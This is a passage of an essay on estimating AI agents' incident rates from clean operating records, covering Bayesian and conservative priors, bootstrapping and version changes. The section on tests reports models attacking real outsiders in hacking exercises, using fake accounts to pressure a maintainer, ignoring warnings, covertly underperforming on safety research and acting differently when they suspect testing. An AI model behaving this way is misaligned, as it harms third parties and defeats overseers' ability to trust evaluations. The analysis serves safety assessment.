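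Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this ignores the evidence from our own survival. If such eruptions were common, we probably wouldn't be here. Suppose people look back over 11 periods, find one eruption, and ask whether the probability per period is 1 in 11 or 1 in 2. If they take their survival for granted, finding just one eruption is about four times more likely at 1 in 2, because when eruptions are common, the people who survive are those who had unusually few. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times more likely at 1 in 11. Taken together, their survival and the single eruption favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

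A coin that lands heads once in 11 tosses gives the same ratio, because the chance of surviving the one eruption is 10% under both hypotheses and cancels out. Thomas therefore thinks the observed frequency is a reasonable estimate after all, at least when the record is long.

He also contrasts two studies of people who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on this diet, finding that none has died of a heart attack is no evidence that the diet is healthy. If the researcher picks ten young people on the diet and they all live to 100, that is good evidence. The first study has the same flaw as a database of surviving funds, while the second follows everyone from the start, as Elton and colleagues did.

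One objection to Thomas's reply is that we couldn't have observed our own extinction, so we are more like the centenarians. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who studies Earth's history and would exist whatever happened here. She would count our survival as evidence that eruptions are rare, and we know the same facts as she does. This answer depends on how to treat one's own existence as evidence, which philosophers still dispute. For someone who takes humanity's survival as given before considering any evidence, only the factor of four in favour of frequent eruptions remains.

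Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, the effect applies to few risks. They limit it to hazards that could have destroyed humanity or its ancestors, that occur with quite uncertain frequency, and that people estimate mainly from Earth's own history. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes meet these conditions, but a collision with a black hole doesn't, because astronomers can estimate its probability from observations of the galaxy. Earth's distant past also contains little information about most man-made hazards. The effect is irrelevant to nearly all AI incidents, such as a deleted database or a fatal car crash, because people remain to record them. It could matter only if someone argued that human extinction from AI must be unlikely because it hasn't happened.

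The clearest case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to bound its frequency without relying on Earth's survival. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. From this they concluded, with 95% confidence, that the events happen on average no more than once per 2.5 billion years. Thomas instead treats the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as an ordinary incident-free record, which gives a bound of about one per 4.5 billion years.

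## Combining a short record with earlier evidence

An organisation usually knows something about an agent before it starts counting clean tasks. The developer has tested it, reviewers may have checked its design and permissions, and the organisation may have used similar agents before. The rule of three leaves out this evidence, so it gives an untested prototype the same bound as a carefully checked product with the same record. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, combines the earlier evidence with the record.

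### Two hypotheses about the agent

Suppose the organisation considers only two possibilities. It gives a 90% probability to a good agent, which causes one serious incident per million tasks, and 10% to a bad one, which causes one per 20,000. A good agent would complete 30,000 tasks without an incident 97% of the time, and a bad one 22% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the record and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The probability that the agent is bad becomes

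0.10 × 0.22 / (0.10 × 0.22 + 0.90 × 0.97) = 2.5%

The clean record has cut the probability that the agent is bad to a quarter of what it was. The reduction would be much smaller if a bad agent were only slightly worse than a good one.

| Bad agent's incident rate | Its chance of 30,000 clean tasks | Probability that the agent is bad, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.25% | 0.03% |
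| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | 5.9% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 90% | 9.4% |

An agent with one incident per 300,000 tasks would be good enough for this organisation, but not for one that needed a rate of one per million tasks. The record would make little difference to the second organisation.

The 90% can come from earlier evidence, which is easiest to combine using odds. Suppose half of the similar agents the organisation has used turned out to be good, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A design review passes 90% of good agents and 30% of bad ones, so passing it triples the odds. Passing a pre-release test with the same pass rates triples them again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. The clean record multiplies the odds by 0.97/0.22, or about 4.35, which gives 39 to 1, or 97.5%.

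We can multiply like this only if the review's errors are independent of the test's. If the test passes every bad agent that got past the reviewers, the odds stay at about 3 to 1, and the chance that the agent is bad after the clean record is 7% instead of 2.5%.

Even a 2.5% chance of a bad agent accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, because the bad agent causes 50 times as many incidents. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini of City, University of London, makes the same point about new aircraft. Suppose engineers claim that a system fails catastrophically once in a billion flights, with a 99% chance of being right. If they are wrong, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The chance of a catastrophe on the next flight could then be about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Claiming a rate of one in a trillion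 instead wouldn't help unless the engineers were also less likely to be wrong.

### A range of possible rates

A real agent could have any incident rate, so the prior should be a curve over all of them. The usual choice is the *gamma distribution*, because it makes the calculation easy. Two numbers describe it, *a* and *b*, and the prior is worth roughly as much as having already seen *a* incidents in *b* tasks. After *k* incidents in *n* further tasks, *a* becomes *a* + *k* and *b* becomes *b* + *n*. The average of the new curve is (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *n*), and Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next *m* tasks will all be clean as

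((*b* + *n*) / (*b* + *n* + *m*))^(*a* + *k*)

People who want to start without an opinion often choose a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, or the *Jeffreys prior*, which gives more weight to low rates. Statisticians like the Jeffreys prior because it gives the same answer whether they work with the incident rate or the average time between incidents.

| Prior | *a* | *b* | 95% upper bound after *n* clean tasks | Chance that the next *n* tasks are clean |
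|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 3/*n* | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 1.92/*n* | 71% |

The flat prior gives the same bound as the rule of three, 1 in 10,000 for the software agent. Unlike with the rule of three, someone who accepts the prior can read the 95% as the probability that the rate is below the bound. The Jeffreys prior gives a bound of 1 in 15,600 from the same record.

Earlier evidence increases *b*. Suppose the agent completed 200,000 simulated tasks without an incident before release, and the organisation counts two simulated tasks as one real task. With a flat prior before the simulation, *b* is 100,000 when the agent starts work and 130,000 after its 30,000 clean tasks. The bound is then 1 in 43,000, and the next 30,000 tasks have an 81% chance of being clean. The two-to-one ratio is a judgement, and at 20 to one the bound would be 1 in 13,000.

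### Candid or conservative priors

Winkler and colleagues object to priors that are meant to express no opinion. The choice among these priors hardly matters when there have been many incidents, but it affects the result when there have been none. For the new X-ray dye that 167 patients had received without a reaction, the upper bound on the risk could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior. The common ones also assign a 50% probability to the dye harming more than half of all patients, which no doctor would believe.

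They recommend using a candid prior instead, which states what people know. For the new dye, they assume an average risk of 0.15%, the same as for the old dye, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the upper bound is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

The curve fitted to those two modest-sounding assumptions is itself a strong assumption. It has *a* = 0.042, which puts most of the probability extremely close to zero. Before any patient has received the dye, the curve implies an even chance that fewer than one patient in 700 million would react to it, which nobody would say if asked directly. The low bound after 167 patients comes more from the shape of this curve than from those patients' results.

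The City researchers avoid this problem by asking only for beliefs that someone can defend, then assuming the least favourable prior that fits them. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a full prior curve usually contains assumptions that nobody has justified, which matter most when there have been few or no failures.

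Winkler and colleagues reply that a cautious assumption can lead to an overly optimistic conclusion. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the test's false positive rate. Using this cautious figure makes a false alarm look likely and puts the baby's chance of having the disorder below 2%, compared with 5.3% under their candid prior.

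Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), of the City group, found the same problem in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. They consider a system that has some chance of being unable to fail, and a prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely if it can fail. This prior seems very pessimistic but can give optimistic predictions, because a system with a rate anywhere near 50% would fail almost immediately, so a few clean runs rule out most of the bad cases. If the software agent had an even chance of being unable to cause a serious incident, this prior would give its next 30,000 tasks a 99.998% chance of being clean, compared with 83% under the least favourable prior.

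Both groups therefore reject carelessly pessimistic priors, and the choice between their methods depends on who has to accept the prior. A doctor or an organisation deciding for itself should use a prior that reflects what it actually believes, because excessive caution also does harm. When a vendor supplies the prior and a regulator relies on the result, the conservative method is better, because the regulator needs to check only one or two beliefs instead of a full probability distribution.

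### Finding the worst prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is the City group's name for its method. Zhao and his co-authors applied it to self-driving cars in 2019, and Zhao and colleagues extended it the following year. Their example starts with two beliefs about the cars' death rate:

- There is a 90% chance that the cars meet an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers.
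- The rate can't be below one death per 10^15 miles, because even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre.

The evidence has to show a 95% probability that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, which is a much weaker claim than the goal.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, so the next step is to find the one that gives the claim the lowest probability after a record without deaths. The 90% could lie anywhere between the floor and the goal. A clean record makes low rates more probable, so the least favourable place for the whole 90% is the highest rate allowed, which is the goal. The remaining 10% could lie anywhere above the goal. Any part below the human rate would support the claim, and any part far above it would soon lose probability as clean miles accumulated. The least favourable place is therefore just above the human rate, where the cars narrowly fail the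 claim and a clean record does least to reduce the 10%.

That leaves two hypotheses, as in the first example. Let θ be the prior belief in the goal, ε the goal and *p* the rate in the claim. Setting the claim's probability to 95% and solving for the number of clean miles gives

*n* = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε)

With θ = 0.9, ε = 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles and *p* = 1.09 per 100 million, the required distance is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. With a 10% belief in the goal, it is 476 million. The 69 million figure holds only if nobody dies and neither the cars nor their driving conditions change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% belief could be justified by a separate safety system that stops the car in an emergency and is simple enough for engineers to verify without relying on machine learning.

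With only these two beliefs as the prior, no driving distance is enough to support a claim stricter than the goal, because the prior doesn't specify how likely such rates are.

A single death also weakens the claim much more than it would under the rule of three. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the hypothesis that the cars are good. Zhao and colleagues calculate that cars with one death would need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of at most 4.1 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. Much of the difference comes from how low the floor is. Raising it from one death per 10^15 miles to one per 10^12 would reduce the 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion, although nobody could tell those two floors apart by observation.

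If the organisation is 90% confident beforehand that the software agent's incident rate is at most one in a million, the formula gives 83,000 clean tasks instead of 300,000. At 300 tasks a day, the agent would need another six months instead of two and a half years.

The least favourable prior depends on the question. This table keeps the 90% belief and the 30,000 clean tasks fixed, and shows where placing the other 10% gives the worst result for each question.

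| Question about the agent | Least favourable rate for the 10% | Worst-case answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it meet the tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000? | Just above 1 in 100,000 | 92% probable |
| How likely is an incident on the next task? | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 430,000 |
| Will the next 30,000 tasks be clean? | 1 in 40,000 | 94% probable |

Using the prior from the first row to answer the second question gives 1 in 590,000, which is too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior this way always errs towards optimism.

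*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops the method for questions like the one in the second row. For example, someone who is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 has to see about 1,000 runs without a failure before the worst-case chance of failure on the next run drops to one in 10,000.

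### Bootstrapping confidence

Sometimes an organisation only has to decide whether to let an agent work for another month, after which it will have more evidence, rather than settle what the agent's incident rate is. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) base a method on this in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, where each incident-free stage supports a claim about the next. They published a fuller version in 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

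The formula comes from Strigini and Povyakalo. Let *P* be the prior probability that the system can't cause an incident at all, and *q* its incident rate if it can. After *n* clean tasks, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is

(*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n*+*m*)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*)

Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses the value that makes this chance smallest. If *q* were very high, the system would already have had an incident. If it were very low, the next stage would probably be clean anyway. The worst value is somewhere in between, and the result depends only on *P* and on how long the next stage is compared with the record. Bishop and his co-authors calculate the prior belief needed for 95% confidence in a clean next stage:

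| Length of the next stage | Prior belief needed |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the clean record | 50% |
| Half of it | 72% |
| The same length | 82% |
| 3 times as long | 90% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

They illustrate staged operation with a fleet of test cars. The developer is 80% sure that the cars are safe and wants 90% confidence in each stage, which allows each stage to be three times as long as the accident-free record before it. One car drives for a month without an accident, and then three cars do the same. Those four car-months allow 12 more. The developer uses nine of them by running nine cars for a month, which brings the total to 13. That allows another 39 car-months, or 4.3 months for the nine cars.

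This plan is weakest in its first month. No clean operation comes before it, so the developer can rely only on the 80% prior belief, and the worst-case chance of an accident is 20% instead of 10%. The developer has to limit the damage in some other way, such as by putting a safety driver in the car or, for an agent, having a person approve each action.

A growing fleet uses up its permitted operation sooner. If the next stage may include *k* times as much driving as the record, a fleet of constant size can run for *k* times as long as it already has. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the fleet can run for only √(*k* + 1) − 1 times as long. With *k* = 5, after a year without an accident, the growing fleet could run for about another year and a half, compared with five years for the constant one. The use of AI systems can grow much faster than that. Tesla's unsupervised mileage grew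 about fivefold between July and October 2026, and at that pace, its cars would drive five times the existing mileage in a little over three months.

### When bootstrapping works

The simplest version requires a real chance that the system can't cause an incident. Bishop and his co-authors find this plausible for a factory crane with a simple, well-checked emergency stop, but not for a car that anyone can buy and drive anywhere. It isn't plausible for a general software agent either. For such systems, they instead use a belief that the incident rate is very low. This works as long as the next stage is short enough that incidents at that rate would add little risk.

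That condition limits how many tasks ahead the organisation can be confident in the software agent. If the good hypothesis is one incident per million tasks, even someone certain of it could be 95% confident of at most 51,000 tasks at a time without an incident. A longer record wouldn't raise that limit. The organisation would need other evidence, such as further testing, to justify belief in a rate below one in a million.

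Past and future tasks must also come from the same mix. A single test car can't sample every region where the fleet will drive, and summer driving is a poor guide to winter driving. The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, which is a strong assumption for software that its developer updates every few weeks.

A single incident ends the argument, because it shows that the system can fail. Bishop and his co-authors defend this for early operation. If a car is supposed to have fewer than one serious accident per 100 million kilometres and has one in its first 100,000, the developer should lose confidence in it. But they acknowledge that the method stops being useful once a large fleet has an accident, which will eventually happen even if the fleet is safe enough.

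### How much the prior decides

The main objection to all these methods is that the conclusion comes from the prior and the clean record adds little. We can test this on the software agent by varying the prior probability that its rate is at most one in a million. The second column gives the worst-case probability that the agent meets the tolerable rate.

| Prior belief | Probability after 30,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for 95% |
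|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 57% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 84% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 92% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 96% | none |

The objection is right for this question. In the worst case, the record multiplies the odds by only 1.3, so anyone who is 95% confident after these 30,000 tasks must have been nearly 94% confident before the agent started work. The last row shows the extreme case, in which a person is already 95% sure and needs no record at all.

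Strong prior beliefs are also hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose previous *n* products all met their target. Someone with no other information should give the next product a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting it too, so a 90% belief requires eight earlier products that all succeeded. If the products were AI agents with a target of one failure in a million tasks, the developer would need about three million clean tasks from each to know that it had met the target, or 24 million in total. The new agent would also have to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

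Expert judgement isn't a reliable substitute. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. But experts in critical software see few products and rarely learn a reliable product's true failure rate. Bishop and his co-authors mention two expensive systems that turned out much worse than expected. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

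The record matters much more when the claim covers only a short future. If the prior belief that the agent can't cause a serious incident is 50% and there is no record, the worst-case chance of completing the next stage without one is 50%. After 30,000 clean tasks, that chance rises to 83% for the next 30,000 tasks and 95% for the next 6,000. It falls back towards 50% as the claim covers more future tasks, and Bishop and his co-authors admit that confidence in a very long period has to come mostly from the prior.

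An organisation that refuses to state a prior still has one. If it gives an agent access to live data, it must already think a disaster in the first week is unlikely. Stating that belief as a number at least lets other people challenge it and check it against what happens later. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes an experiment to validate this kind of reasoning, from confidence that software has no faults to a prediction of how long it will run without failing. AI developers could do something similar by writing down their confidence before each release and comparing it with the incidents that follow. They release new versions far more often than builders of nuclear plants or aircraft, so they should find out sooner whether the predictions they hold with 90% confidence come true nine times out of ten, at least for incidents common enough to show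 up between releases.

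## Deciding whether past operation still represents the system

Every bound so far assumes that the agent's future work will resemble its past work. An update to the agent or a new kind of task can break that assumption. The agent may also behave differently in a test than in real use, or become capable of harm that its earlier versions could not cause. In each case, some of the clean record no longer counts as evidence of safety, and the organisation has to decide how much.

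### When the system changes

Suppose the organisation updated the software agent after 24,000 tasks, so only 6,000 of the 30,000 ran on the current version. Those 6,000 tasks alone give an upper bound of 1 in 2,000, five times as high as the bound from the whole record.

Engineers call a system "proven in use" when they rely on its past operation as evidence of safety. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts such evidence only from an identical system under identical conditions of use. Under that rule, the 24,000 older tasks are not acceptable evidence. The rule would also prevent most AI agents from demonstrating a low incident rate. If an agent does 300 tasks a day and is updated every six weeks, each version completes 12,600 tasks, and the bound on its incident rate never falls below 1 in 4,200.

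Salako and colleagues think this is arguably too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so older experience is still relevant, though less so. They therefore ask how confident the organisation is that the new version is no worse than the old one, which they call *confidence in improvement*, and apply conservative Bayesian inference to both versions at once.

Suppose the organisation is 90% confident that each version has an incident rate of at most one in a million, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. It wants a 95% probability that the new version meets the tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000. The least favourable prior that fits these beliefs has four parts:

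- 85% on both versions having a rate of one in a million
- 5% on both being just above the tolerable rate
- 5% on the old version being perfect and the new one just above the tolerable rate
- 5% on the old version failing at every task and the new one being good

The old version's first clean task eliminates the last possibility. After *a* clean tasks by the old version and *b* by the new one, the probability that the new version is good enough is at least

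0.85*G* / (0.85*G* + 0.05*e*^(−(*a*+*b*)/100,000) + 0.05*e*^(−*b*/100,000)), where *G* = *e*^(−(*a*+*b*)/1,000,000)

For 24,000 old tasks and 6,000 new ones, this gives 90.7%. Ignoring the old record gives 90.5%, so the old tasks add almost nothing. A longer old record can help much more, as the table shows.

| Clean tasks by the old version | Clean tasks the new version needs, if the organisation is 95% confident it is no worse | If 99% confident |
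|---|---|---|
| Old record ignored | 83,000 | 83,000 |
| 24,000 | 80,000 | 63,000 |
| 100,000 | 58,000 | 2,000 |
| 220,000 | 48,000 | none |
| 1 million | 123,000 | none |

The 123,000 is surprising because more good evidence about the old version has made the test of the new one longer. This happens because a million clean tasks make it more likely that the old version is perfect, and the least favourable prior pairs a perfect old version with an unacceptable new one. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to that pairing, since experience wouldn't normally support it. But none of the stated beliefs rules it out, so the organisation would need evidence for a further belief that does. If the organisation is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the old version's record doesn't shorten the test, however long that record is.

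The right level of confidence depends on what changed. High confidence is reasonable if the organisation only removed a permission or added an independent check that can block the agent's actions, because nearly everything the new version could do wrong was already possible for the old one. For a bug fix, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar fixes have made things worse. Under the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a developer's earlier products, 95% confidence requires 18 previous updates without any making the agent worse, and 99% confidence requires 98.

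Replacing the agent's underlying model is a much bigger change. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how eight models behaved in 100 simulated hacking exercises at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
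|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These figures don't justify 95% confidence that the next model will be no worse. A new model can also fail in ways its predecessor didn't. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI test in which Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when a coding task looked like safety research, and 16% when a matched task looked like capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown this problem.

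An organisation should start a new record of incident-free operation when the underlying model changes, and log the model's version with every task so that it can separate the records later. For smaller changes, it can publish one bound on the incident rate for the current version and another for all versions combined, and explain why it thinks the older tasks still count.

### When the use changes

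Suppose the agent had access to live systems, such as the customer database, in 300 of the 30,000 tasks. The upper bound on the incident rate for those tasks alone is 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall, so the organisation should report a bound for each class of use.

| Class of use | Clean tasks | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising documents | 20,700 | 1 in 6,900 |
| Editing files | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
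| Sending messages | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Access to live systems | 300 | 1 in 100 |

If the agent's update affected all classes equally, only 60 of the live tasks ran on the current version, and the bound for those is 5%.

The organisation can also work out a bound for a new mix of tasks. Salako and colleagues write a system's overall failure rate as a sum over types of task:

*r* = *t*_1*q*_1 + *t*_2*q*_2 + …

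Here *t* is the share of tasks that belong to a type, and *q* is the failure rate for that type. Changing the mix of tasks changes the shares but not the rates. By the rule of three, the clean record rules out any set of rates that would have caused more than three incidents on average. In the worst remaining case, all the risk lies in the type whose share will grow by the largest factor, so the overall bound rises by that factor. If live tasks go from 1% of the work to 20%, the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500.

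Growth like this is likely, because a clean record encourages people to trust the agent with more. The organisation can't easily wait for evidence about live tasks, because at three a day, 300,000 of them would take 274 years. It could instead let the agent handle documents unattended and have a person approve each action on a live system.

The theorem about old and new versions also covers a move to new conditions. In one of Salako and colleagues' examples, a company has tested its self-driving cars in one city and wants to use them in another. For each city, the company starts with the same 90% belief as in Zhao and colleagues' example and has to support the same claim, with the human death rate rounded to one per 100 million miles. Without the first city's record, it needs about 75 million miles without a death in the second city. If it is 95% confident that the second city is no harder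 to drive in, 460 million miles without a death in the first city reduce this to about 17 million. At 80% confidence, the first city's record again makes no difference.

### When the system treats its situation as a test

Tests cost less than real operation, and they can put a model in situations that it would seldom meet otherwise. But clean test runs should count toward the record of incident-free operation only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real operation.

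AISI's hacking exercise from July 2026 gives reasons to doubt this. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with several models, ten of which included actions against real outsiders. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of 79 for the other models. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the researchers weren't yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

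The institute published its follow-up in October, with a summary in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the worst run in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. They added up to 16 statements to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm somebody. But it carried on attacking in every replay, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 replays. A model's answers about how it should act are therefore a poor substitute for a record of its behaviour.

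Anthropic ran its own replays, and an explicit warning worked much better when it came before the attack began. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that this warning cut the share of replays in which Mythos 5 started the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. The two sets of results are probably consistent, because AISI added its statements when the model was already about to submit the code. If models do become harder to stop once they have started, thousands of incident-free five-minute tasks are weak evidence about tasks that last a day.

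Mythos 5 often justified the attack by writing that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were bad. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also have. A model that attacks only because it thinks nobody involved is real will look more dangerous in tests than it would be in operation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against excusing bad behaviour for this reason, since Mythos 5 claimed that a real person was simulated. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its models appeared to think they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, even though that traffic was real use.

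The opposite error matters more for clean records, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models, which rarely or never attacked, raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models are safer or just better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is even harder to interpret, because it wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and much of it relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect their actual reasoning.

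Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs, which gives an upper bound of 1% on the attempt rate if every run counts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audits, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 36% of that model's transcripts. The figure for the newer Mythos 5.2 was 43%. If we discard 36% of the 300 runs, 192 remain and the bound rises to 1.6%.

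Even that is probably too low. The 300 runs were three repetitions of 100 scenarios, so they aren't independent. The 192 aren't a random sample either, because the situations most likely to make a model misbehave may also look the most like tests. A better correction would require knowing how much the awareness changes behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2, in either direction.

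In UK AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute could not rule out that they behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested.

An organisation should keep clean test runs out of its count of tasks and report them separately, but harmful behaviour in a test should still count against the model. Clean runs are weaker evidence than failures because a model can pass a test without being safe. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not indicate misalignment as severe as its cybersecurity incidents revealed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the earlier Mythos Preview went through a 24-hour review before wider use inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards,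 in monitored use. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on staged deployment and live monitoring than on pre-release tests.

### When danger begins above some level of capability

In his 2024 essay *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common argument that we can relax about a new AI model because people warned about the previous ones and nothing terrible happened. He reasons that if something becomes dangerous at an unknown level, a cautious person will start warning before it reaches that level. Those first warnings will all be wrong, and everyone will have learned to ignore warnings by the time the danger is real.

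Alexander gives the example of a doctor who keeps raising the dose of an experimental drug. Each harmless dose makes a worried colleague look sillier, but a large enough dose of any drug will hurt the patient. Similarly, people could have wrongly predicted Fidel Castro's death year after year, but the best estimate of his chance of dying in a given year would still have come from an actuarial table. Alexander makes the same point about people who worry about AI models trained with a certain amount of computation, and then about models trained with ten times as much.

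Weaker models have no statistical exposure to a danger that requires more capability than they have. Even if ten of them completed 300,000 tasks between them without incident, the rule of three would not give a bound on the risk from an eleventh model that can do things they couldn't.

But earlier harmless models do provide some evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that danger begins at one of the next ten levels of capability, with each level equally likely, and a 10% chance that it never begins.

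| Levels that turned out harmless | Chance that the next level is dangerous | Chance that danger never begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 16% | 18% |
| 9 | 47% | 53% |

Each harmless level makes it more likely that the danger doesn't exist, as the optimists say, but it also makes the estimated risk of the next level higher than the estimate for the last one, as Alexander would expect. Both results follow from the same starting beliefs, and the size of the estimated risk depends mostly on what those beliefs are. Someone who started out 90% sure that the danger doesn't exist would put the risk at the tenth level at about 1%.

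The weakest point in Alexander's argument is that a believer in a doomsday prophecy could use the same reasoning to excuse any number of failed predictions. Failed predictions can be excused this way only if there is separate evidence that a threshold exists. We have that evidence in his examples, because we know that people die and that drugs are toxic in large amounts.

The other reply is that failed warnings are evidence about the people who gave them, and the strength of that evidence depends on what they predicted. Suppose three forecasters assess five new models, and all five turn out to be harmless. The first forecaster gave each model a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the second 10% and the third 80%. The probabilities they gave to all five being harmless were therefore 95%, 59% and 0.03%. Compared with the first forecaster, the second has lost credibility by a factor of only 1.6,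 but the third has lost it by a factor of about 3,000, so a sixth warning from the third deserves little attention.

Many public warnings don't include a probability, which makes them hard to score. A person who would warn about every model, whatever the evidence, provides no information by doing so. We can ignore that person's warnings, but their unreliability doesn't make the danger any less likely than the other evidence suggests.

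For AI agents, some of that other evidence comes from examining why a model did no harm. GPT-5.5 attempted no deliveries in 500 runs of AISI's exercises. When Järviniemi and colleagues read its reasoning, they found that it mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, and less often because an attack would be wrong or out of scope. They suggest that this may partly explain why OpenAI's more capable models went further. A clean record may well carry over to the next model if it comes from good judgement, but not if it comes from a lack of skill that the next model overcomes.

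## Drawing evidence from precursors and stress tests

Serious incidents may be too rare to measure in 30,000 tasks, but their precursors often aren't. A *precursor* is a less serious event that shares a cause with the incident of concern and happens more often. Road injuries, for example, are more common than road deaths. An organisation can count precursors, or it can provoke failures in a test and work out what the results imply for normal use. Both methods need far less operation than the rule of three requires, but they rely on a conversion factor that may be wrong.

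### Injuries and deaths

In the American figures that Kalra and Paddock use, there are about 71 reported injuries per death. Estimating either rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. At human rates, it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to observe that many deaths, but only 125 million to observe that many injuries. Waymo's cars have already driven more than twice the distance needed for injuries.

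If self-driving cars caused 71 injuries for every death, as human drivers do, their death rate would be their injury rate divided by 71. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would then be enough to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do, instead of 275 million miles without a death. Even if they might cause only a fifth as many injuries per death, 20 million miles without an injury would be enough.

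Including estimated unreported injuries raises the ratio of injuries to deaths from 71 to about 94. The ratio may also be different for machines. A self-driving car that never follows too closely but occasionally fails to detect a lorry across its path would injure few people for each one it killed, so its low injury rate would make it look much safer than it was.

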